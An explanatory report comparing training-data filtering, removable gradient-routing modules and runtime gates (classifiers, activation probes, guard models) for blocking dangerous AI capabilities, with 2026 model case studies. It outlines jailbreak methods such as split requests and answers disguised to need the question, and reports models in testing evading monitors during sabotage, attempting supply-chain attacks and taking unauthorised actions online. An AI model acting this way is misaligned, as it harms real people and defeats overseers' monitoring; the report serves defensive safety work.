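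Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and tested the version that kept only virology. GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at nearly every size. With all three methods, the ratio for the removed subjects fell as models grew, the same encouraging trend that other researchers found for filtering. Roland and colleagues point out in their blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and that the ratio fell because the ordinary model they are measured against improved even more.

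The larger models also recovered less of the removed knowledge during the fine-tuning attack, but the attack used 512 passages for every model while the training data grew with model size. By the paper's figures, 512 passages equal about a fifth of the training text on each sensitive subject for the smallest model and only 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a larger model would presumably collect more text.

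Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did better on virology than the trend predicted, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients for that run. They had been giving the modules extra sensitive text to make up for a weakness in the old procedure, and they didn't reduce the amount when they fixed the weakness.

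### When half the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues also removed the labels from a random half of the training data for a model with 400 million weights. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module on, while the filter and the adapter method treated it as general text. With all the modules off, GRAM's ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the other two methods. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, 0.96 compared with 0.99.

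This is a large difference, but the test puts filtering at a disadvantage because a developer with labels for half of the documents could use them to train a classifier and catch many of the rest. The missing labels were also random, so the unlabelled virology papers closely resembled the labelled ones and the virology module could absorb them easily. A real classifier's misses are more systematic, and a module might not absorb them as well, which Roland and colleagues list as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic on this point because its labels contained a real classifier's mistakes, and the modules had a smaller advantage over filtering in that experiment.

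### What modules offer that deletion does not

A filtered model has the same gaps for every user. With GRAM, a developer could give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. The laboratory's version would be close to an ordinary model, since virology reached a ratio of about 0.98 with the module on in a model with 800 million weights. The developer can also provide part of the capability by multiplying the module's output by a number between 0 and 1.

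Ordinary users can't use a jailbreak to switch on a module that their version of the model lacks. They can still put hazardous text in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

The disadvantage is that the complete weights still contain the sensitive knowledge. Anyone who stole them would have the full version without having to retrain it. A fault in the software that assigns versions to users could also give the wrong person access. Filtering avoids both problems because no full version exists. Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules, and the released model would then be in much the same position as a filtered one.

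GRAM is also far from everyday use. It has not been applied to any of Anthropic's production models, and the company says "we're not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues warn that it would complicate a large training run considerably. They also don't know how post-training would affect the separation. It might spread sensitive knowledge into the core or teach the core to depend on a module. All their results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone with a task. Some dangerous skills may also overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

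### Whether routing is better than filtering

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post about the 2024 experiments, argues that routing copes better with wrong labels than filtering does, allows different versions for different users and lets developers see when a model uses dangerous knowledge. One commenter objected that leading developers care most about performance, which routing had reduced. The same commenter said there was much stronger evidence that filtering resists fine-tuning in open-weight models, and thought routing's main benefit was that it is practical in more situations. Another commenter estimated a 63% or so chance that the rest of the network would still learn the unwanted behaviour, because gradients could pass back through the reserved weights and teach earlier layers.

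Later work addresses some of these objections. Selective Gradient Masking cancels updates to the general weights in every layer when text has a sensitive label, so the earlier layers can't learn directly from that text. Restoring the sensitive knowledge also took as much fine-tuning in the masked model as in one trained with a strict filter. GRAM lost little general performance. But these results come from models much smaller than the leading ones. If a developer has good labels and wants only one version of a model, filtering is simpler and leaves no full set of weights, with the sensitive modules included, to protect. Modules make more sense when the developer needs several versions or can't label the data reliably.

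Cloud and colleagues suggest that a provider could monitor a module without deleting it, and restrict access when strong activity suggests that the model is using the knowledge stored there. The forum post proposes a similar use in testing. A developer could keep what a model knows about its own evaluations in one module, switch the module off and see whether the model behaves differently. A change might mean that the model had been adjusting its behaviour for the test.

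## Building and testing a runtime gate

One form of runtime gate would monitor a module that holds sensitive knowledge. Developers can also build gates for ordinary models, using classifiers that process the conversation or much smaller ones that process the model's activations.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a gate that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous subject. They reason that a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers about many steps and couldn't tell which were wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally wouldn't help much.

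### From a written policy to a trained classifier

Building the gate starts with a written policy, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. It lists the kinds of content the classifiers should block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals, and the kinds they should allow, such as high-school chemistry. The list of allowed content is essential for limiting how often the system refuses harmless requests.

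A language model without refusal training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks, and have a model generate new attacks. They also add harmless questions and answers collected from contractors.

A developer could start from public datasets instead, but these don't all define harm in the same way. For *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a language model relabel 1.9 million public examples and kept only 58% of them. When the new label differed from the original, the model labeled the example three more times, and the researchers marked it as borderline if those labels differed from each other.

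Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on their examples. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the reply while the model is still writing it, because users expect the text to appear straight away. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the service cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the estimate after t tokens is

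pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where sₜ is the classifier's score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first, each token's score counts separately, which keeps the learning stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the gate works in use, since a lower score can't bring back a reply that the service has already cut off.

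The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. They chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on sets of mostly ordinary conversations below fixed limits.

### Two tests of two different systems

In the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a strict prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with one from an unrestricted model and graded it by how much of the same detail it contained.

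The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on this and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half of the unrestricted model's detail. No participant got answers with detail similar to that model's on more than six questions, even across all of their reports. Many of the best reports took advantage of the grading, for example with answers that scored points through sheer length. One report seemed to succeed completely, but it had exposed a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

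The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more practical version to block chemical weapons information, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. This version stopped 95% of 5,681 automatically generated attacks of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, though by more for questions about chemistry, and the computing needed to run the service rose by 23.7%.

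The system that people tested for thousands of hours is therefore different from the one with the low refusal rate. Automated attacks are also a weaker test than attacks by people who adapt to what they find.

Sharma and colleagues estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. They treat a weapons project as a series of independent steps, with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. An attacker would get detailed answers to every step of a ten-step project only 0.6% of the time. Assuming the steps are independent probably makes the gate look better than it is, because a trick that works on one step is likely to work on similar ones.

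### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that later testing found in this design. Some attackers split a request into pieces that looked harmless. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not receive.

Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one trick and 49% with another. Since the two results differ so much, attackers could probably find other tricks that reduce accuracy less.

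Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the question first and then checks the question and answer together as the answer is generated. This change increased the computation the gate needed by about half, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

### Why a cheap first stage saves so much

As developers do when they filter training data, a provider can run a small classifier on everything and a larger one only on the exchanges that the small one flags. The average cost of checking an exchange is then

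cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of exchanges that reach the second. A flagged exchange gets a closer look instead of a refusal, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

In Anthropic's first two-stage gate, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, so the gate used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the gate's compute.

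To cut that part of the cost, Cunningham and colleagues used a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the activations the model has already calculated in order to answer. A linear probe gives each token the score

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

where aₜ is the list of activations at token t, and w and b are learned. For an open model with 27 billion weights, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. The first stage then costs almost nothing. Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the cost fell from 0.43 to about 0.055, an eightfold saving.

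Training the probe took some care, because each example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless sentence and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that sentence towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position in the text the weight

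weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ / τ)

where z̄ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The positions where the probe is most confident of harm then count most. A harmless opening has little effect, but a confident false alarm in a harmless reply gets a large penalty. The averaging also keeps one odd token from blocking a reply.

The probe did almost as well on about 7,000 recorded attacks as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it raised more false alarms on harmless science questions. The two made different mistakes, so the finished gate combines their scores for exchanges that reach the second stage.

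| Gate | Computing, relative to the first design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

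A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final gate, nobody got such answers to all eight.

The saving in computing is large and well explained, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk jailbreaks. Finding only one is encouraging, but if the attempts were independent, a gate no more secure than the first would do this well by chance about 12% of the time. The tests also used different Claude models, and some used different questions and payments. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third gate in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

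Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier design's 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third.

### Long prompts and disguised ones

Google DeepMind has also put probes into its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a probe that works on short prompts can fail completely on long ones. They hid harmful requests in large amounts of ordinary program code. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a few suspicious tokens among hundreds of thousands barely change the average.

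Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but creates another, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain one high-scoring token. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise. Their probe takes a weighted average of the scores in each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Check | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
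|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe that takes the highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge requests | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

For the last column, a language model rewrote each attack as part of a story. The chosen probe missed over two fifths of these attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth, even though the language model made only one attempt at each rewrite. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

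They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but used a different rule from Anthropic's. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Flash handles the cases in between. This combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

"Fewer errors" depends on how a provider weighs different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A provider worried about biological weapons might choose very different weights, which could make a different probe the best choice. The study also covers only what users send, so it doesn't show how well the probes would catch a harmful reply.

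### Guard models

A developer who runs an open-weight model can add a guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a label, which tends to make the labels more accurate but makes the models slow.

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tried to keep the benefit of written reasoning without the delay. They started with a guard model that writes out the most innocent reading of a prompt, then the most harmful one, and then compares them. They trained a second model, LR-GUARD, to do this with 32 special tokens that it processes all at once. LR-GUARD is built on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

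LR-GUARD is 19.4 times as fast as the model it learned from on single prompts, and about 11 times as fast on batches of 50. Its F1 scores on three public tests were 0.88, 0.89 and 0.84 when the researchers trained it on data from the same collection as each test. A version trained on one collection, WildGuardMix, scored 0.69 on prompts from another, ToxicChat. A developer can therefore expect a lower score on its own users' prompts until it has labelled some of them.

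### Ten million requests a day

A gate that scores well in tests can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its gate has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% (invented figures). The gate stops 95 harmful requests and lets 5 through. It also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

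This gate would have an F1 score of 0.97 on a test set in which half the prompts are harmful. On the service's real traffic, its score is about 0.02, because harmful requests are as rare there as harmful documents are in a training corpus.

The provider therefore can't treat a blocked request as proof of bad intent or close every account that triggers the gate. It could instead look for accounts with many blocked requests on the same subject, since a determined user won't stop after one try. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of success but leave about 13 blocked requests on the user's record.

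Each of the five missed requests affects only one exchange. If the provider finds the request, it can add the trick to the training examples and retrain the classifier to block it for all users. By contrast, a document that a training-data filter misses may leave knowledge in every copy of the model. A universal jailbreak narrows this difference, because anyone who learns it can use it for almost any question until the provider notices.

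### What an outside check cannot decide

Better classifiers will miss less, but two theoretical papers argue that no check outside the model can catch everything. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with requests and answers that contain computer programs. To judge whether a program is harmful, a check has to work out what the program would do, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can do this for every program. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, but virus scanners face much the same difficulty in practice.

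The paper's next argument also holds for texts of limited length. For any text x that a provider allows and any text y that it forbids, there is a reversible code that turns y into x. A user who knows the code can recover y from x, so the provider should forbid x too. The same reasoning applies to every allowed text, so the provider must either forbid everything or allow everything.

This argument assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes, and that the check has no information about which code the user has chosen. An exchange classifier can at least read the user's instructions, and the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested made the model much less accurate. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the instructions can be a program, which brings back the problem of judging programs. The result is best read as ruling out a guarantee, and it doesn't show how often a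 good classifier will fail.

The argument most relevant to everyday use is that a user could ask for several ordinary pieces of software in separate conversations and assemble them into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This requires no secret code. A check that reads one conversation at a time can't catch it, because each request and answer is harmless by itself. The user has to know how the parts fit together, so the method probably helps a skilled attacker more than a novice. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem by limiting who gets access and monitoring what each user does over time.

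*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines checks that use less computation than the model they protect. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long calculation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and follow the request, but an input check that runs for much less time can't detect the puzzle.

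The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. It shows that some models could not be protected by any fast input check, but it does not show that today's models are among them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. They assume the check is weaker than the model because a provider with an equally powerful check could use it in place of the model.

An output check might still catch the reply, since the model has to solve the puzzle before it can answer. Ball and colleagues' second proof covers output checks and holds even if the check runs for longer than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They note that output checks are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so this proof matters less for explicit weapon instructions. Neither proof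 covers probes, because a probe reads the model's activations.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its gate

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This ability is in the weights, so the safety of the public version depends on refusal training and runtime gates.

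The gates include classifiers that read Astra's activations. OpenAI also searches past conversations for misuse and reruns earlier jailbreaks to check that they still fail. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that look risky and monitors more of their activity, which may help against users who spread a harmful project over several conversations.

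Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra is limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security problems, and is blocked from creating exploits. OpenAI plans to give trusted users more access through its Daybreak programme. It expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks that don't seem related to cybersecurity.

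Tests with fewer restrictions show how much ability the gates hold back. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks when it had the access meant for trusted defenders. On a newer set of 20 flaws, it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

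The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also examined Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model attempted supply-chain attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source software. Such attacks plant harmful code in software that other people rely on.

Testers who switch off a gate also need other ways to contain the model. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a different test, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two.

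Anyone who stole Astra's weights could run the model without the classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encrypting saved copies of the model as a precaution. OpenAI also runs a gate that checks Astra's written reasoning and stops actions the user hasn't authorised. The company found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

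## Choosing and combining the two kinds of gate

OpenAI can protect Astra with runtime gates because it keeps the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, so the choice between a training-data filter and a runtime gate depends first on how the developer plans to release the model.

### Six questions

The developer should first ask who will hold the weights. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only where people use the model through interfaces the developer monitors. This makes a filter the main safeguard for an open-weight model. If a filter isn't enough, the developer can decide not to release the weights. For a hosted model, the runtime gate is the main safeguard, and a filter is a second layer in case someone gets past the gate or steals the weights.

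The choice also depends on whether the danger lies in the model's knowledge or its conduct. Filters are best at removing facts. For conduct such as deceiving users or taking unauthorised actions, deleting examples from the training data tends to achieve little and can backfire. Adding examples of good conduct has worked better in experiments, and a runtime gate can check what the model does.

The developer then has to consider whether harmful items can be recognised individually. A content filter can recognise a paper on making a virus more contagious, but it is of little use against lists of numbers that carry a teacher model's preferences, or several ordinary software requests that a user later combines into ransomware. A provider that hosts the model can at least look for patterns across a user's conversations, which favours runtime checks.

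A fourth question is whether the information is easy to find elsewhere. If it is, a model with a search tool can read it even if the filter removed it from the training data, while a runtime gate can check the pages the model retrieves and what it does with them. O'Brien and colleagues once played down this risk because an attacker could use the same search tool without the model. O'Brien now thinks this argument relied too much on the chatbots of 2025. O'Brien can write code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. An agent could similarly help an attacker who already has the right papers, so public information can still be dangerous when combined with a capable model.

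A filter takes knowledge away from everyone, including legitimate users, so it suits material that few people need for good reasons. The discussion on O'Brien's page quotes Sarah Edwards, a British MP, who asked at a hearing in October 2026 why models for specific public-sector tasks need to train on everything. Many of them probably don't, and a broad filter would do little harm to such a model. But a general assistant also serves virologists and security engineers. A runtime gate can treat these users differently from the public, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* raises the possibility of offering restricted biology capabilities to researchers this way. Removable modules could do the same, but they are still experimental.

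Runtime gates can also hinder legitimate work. O'Brien reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable flag some engineering tasks in O'Brien's safety research, such as analysing how efficiently a training run uses its chips.

If a developer needs to be able to change the decision after release, a runtime gate on a hosted model is the better choice, because correcting a filter takes further training. A developer who is unsure about a subject should leave it out of the training data at first, since adding it later is easier than removing it.

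### Three models

The answers differ for a general language model with open weights, a leading model offered only as a hosted service, and an open model of DNA or proteins.

| Question | Open-weight language model | Hosted frontier model | Open biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Anyone | The developer, unless someone steals them | Anyone |
| Knowledge or conduct? | Both | Both | Mainly knowledge |
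| Are harmful items recognisable one by one? | Often in biology, less often in hacking | Often, but not when a user splits up a request | Yes, many databases label sequences by organism |
| Is the information easy to find elsewhere? | Some of it | Some of it, and the model can often search | Mostly, in public databases |
| Do legitimate users need it? | Some do | Many do, including specialists | Yes, especially virologists |
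| Can the developer change the decision later? | Not for copies already downloaded | Yes | Not for copies already downloaded |
| Main safeguard | Training-data filter | Runtime gate | Training-data filter, or hosting the model |

The developer of the open-weight language model should filter hazardous biology thoroughly, then add refusal training and circuit breaking to make casual misuse harder. Filtering is fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour.

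Someone can still get around this by fine-tuning the model on the missing subject, putting the relevant papers in the prompt, or doing both. The filter also doesn't cover subjects it wasn't designed for, or prevent bad behavior that someone trains into the model later.

O'Brien now says that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety, and worries that the 2025 paper was too optimistic. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable. Developers would have to stop a model from learning the filtered subject later or reasoning about it in a prompt, and O'Brien thinks this will take new science, not just more of the known techniques.

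For the hosted frontier model, the developer relies mainly on the runtime gate and on monitoring that follows users across conversations. The developer could also filter out of the training data details that have almost no legitimate use, and perhaps information about its own tests and oversight. Anyone who steals the weights, or finds a universal jailbreak before the provider does, could still get the dangerous knowledge that remains. A careful attacker could also spread a project over several accounts so that no single one looks suspicious.

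The open biology model needs a different approach because its input is a DNA or protein sequence rather than a request in words. It can't refuse in conversation, and a runtime gate would have to judge the sequence itself. Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse of these models.

That reliance is risky, because researchers needed few resources to reverse the filter in protein models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* describes the effectiveness of filtering as unclear, particularly against determined people who fine-tune a model. It proposes BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how robust such safeguards are, for example by checking whether a genome model can predict the effects of mutations. Scale, which worked on the same study, reports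 that common techniques can recover harmful knowledge from these models.

The filter therefore protects mainly against people who use the model without modifying it. If a model's abilities with viruses would be dangerous if misused, the developer would do better to host the model and give access to vetted laboratories.

### What developers say they remove

Developers rarely publish enough detail to show how well their filters work. In the model card for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, OpenAI writes that it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The passage, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), leaves out how much text OpenAI removed and what difference that made.

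Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on the study by O'Brien and colleagues, told Fortune that leading companies could certainly do this kind of filtering, but "who knows if they do it". She said they keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. A company may therefore have a good filter that it can't easily describe in public.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the text was removed from mid-training, a later stage of training on selected data. If so, the model may still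 have learned about hacking from ordinary web text in the first stage.

On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often but kept about nine tenths of the unfiltered version's score. The test may have been too easy to show the full effect, since the unfiltered version was close to the maximum. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the results, and O'Brien considers them pretty weak.

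Kimi K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor on the test, so filtering limited the growth of its hacking ability but didn't reverse it. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

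Moonshot plans to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. Its stated aim is to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so it loosens whenever another company releases a stronger model. But an attacker with few resources may gain a lot from a model well behind the best ones, especially if it is free and nobody monitors its use.

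Meta combined filtering with several other safeguards, so the filter's contribution is hard to judge. Meta attributes Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to pretraining data filtering, safety training and checks in the surrounding system. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* describes protections at every stage, starting with the data.

Muse Spark nevertheless scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, close to GPT-5.4 (88.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.1%). Despite Meta's filtering, the model evidently knows the kind of biology on this test about as well as its competitors do. The filter may have targeted more specific and more dangerous material that the test deliberately avoids. But Meta also rated the model as likely "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, based on a version trained to help even with harmful requests. That version presumably had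 the same filtered pretraining. If so, filtering alone didn't reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The later safeguards had a clear effect. Meta's assistant refused 98.0% of requests on a test of dangerous biology questions, compared with 21.2% for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. However, Meta tested its biology and chemistry refusals only against fixed attack templates, and it plans to add attacks that adapt to the model's replies. On a broader test of content rules, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. Meta acknowledges that it doesn't describe all its safeguards for biology and chemistry.

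In October 2026, Meta also released the weights of its Muse Spark Open model. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* reports that the model received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without guardrails. The effects of this training remain in the downloaded weights, but earlier experiments give little reason to expect them to survive hostile fine-tuning.

The developers of the biology models Evo 2 and ESM3-open have been more specific about which viral sequences they left out, so outsiders can check which subjects are missing. But they can't measure exactly how Evo 2's filter changed the model without an unfiltered version to compare it with.

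European rules encourage filtering without making it compulsory. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a chapter on models that could pose systemic risks. The chapter's examples of safety mitigations include filtering and cleaning training data, and monitoring inputs and outputs. Signatories must choose mitigations that suit the way they release the model and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. An open-weight developer would struggle to meet that standard with runtime gates alone, and the recovery experiments suggest that a filter may not meet it either.

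### Is filtering worth it for a hosted model?

The case for filtering is weakest for frontier models that stay on the developer's servers. If the developer removes only text about weapons, a strong model may still work out much of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology and chemistry. Removing enough biology and chemistry to prevent this makes the model less useful for medicine and other research, and that loss could outweigh the reduction in risk.

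Even a perfect filter wouldn't stop an agent with search tools from looking up hazardous facts. To prevent this, the provider would need a runtime gate, or training that makes the model decline to use what it finds. But a safeguard that works on hazardous facts the model has just read should usually also work on those it remembers. The filter then seems redundant, and unlike the gate, it can't adapt to new jailbreaks.

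This argument is strong if the gate works and the weights are secure. A simple calculation shows how much depends on those two conditions. Let A be the harm that users of the hosted service would do without any safeguards, m the share that gets past the runtime gate, and T the expected harm from stolen weights. If a filter leaves a share u of the model's dangerous usefulness, the remaining harm is

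harm = u · (m · A + T)

Suppose, with invented figures, that A is 100, T is 5 and the gate misses 2%. Without a filter or a gate, the harm is 105, and a filter that halves the model's dangerous usefulness prevents 52.5 of it. With the gate, the harm is 7 (2% of A, plus T), so the same filter prevents only 3.5. The loss to science is the same in both cases, so a provider with a good gate may decide against filtering.

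However, 5 of the remaining 7 units come from theft, and improving the gate can't reduce those. A provider that doubts its security, or expects to release the weights one day, has a much stronger reason to filter. The formula still overstates the filter's benefit because it assumes u is the same for everyone. Users with a search tool may lose less than half of the model's help, and thieves with enough skill and data can retrain the model.

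To limit the harm filtering does to science, a developer could replace the removed text with harmless biology. It could also pretrain one model on filtered data, offer it to most users, and train a copy further on the removed text for registered specialists. This should cost far less than pretraining two models. Most people would never notice the gaps in the general version, although biology students might. The specialists' version would still need runtime gates and tight security, and further training might not teach it the subject as well as pretraining on the full data would.

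The evidence doesn't settle how much filtering is worth. O'Brien says the positive results from Chen and colleagues and from the EleutherAI study are hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI. The positive results come from models far smaller than today's leading ones and rest mostly on multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to what an agent with a search tool could do. If a filtered frontier model with search were nearly as dangerous as an unfiltered one, filtering would be hard to justify for a hosted service with secure weights. If the filtered model lacked the background knowledge to use what it found, filtering would be worth much more than the critics suppose.

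### Evidence that a filtered model is safe

A developer who claims that a model is safe because of its filtered data should be able to provide five kinds of evidence.

1. A comparison with an unfiltered model that had the same size and amount of training and knows the subject well. The test should leave out questions that a model can answer by guessing.
2. Results on the subjects closest to the one removed. For a filter on hazardous biology, these include virology, genetics and vaccine research. An average over many school subjects could hide a large loss in one of them.
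3. The cost of restoring the knowledge, including data and skilled work as well as computing. The developer should report how much fine-tuning it took to match the unfiltered model, or how far the attack got before it stopped. People who want the attack to succeed should run it, and the developer should also try harmless fine-tuning.
4. Tests in which the model receives the missing information, both in the prompt and through a search tool. These should include long tasks in which the model has to find and combine several sources.
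5. A description of what the filter removed, with the definition of the subject, the threshold, the share of the data removed and an estimate of what the filter missed. If publishing some of this would help an attacker, the developer can show it to independent evaluators.

O'Brien and colleagues provide most of this evidence, which is about their own models. It supports the claim that the models lack certain facts until someone supplies them, and that training those facts back in takes far more work than removing a refusal. It doesn't support an unqualified claim that the models are safe.
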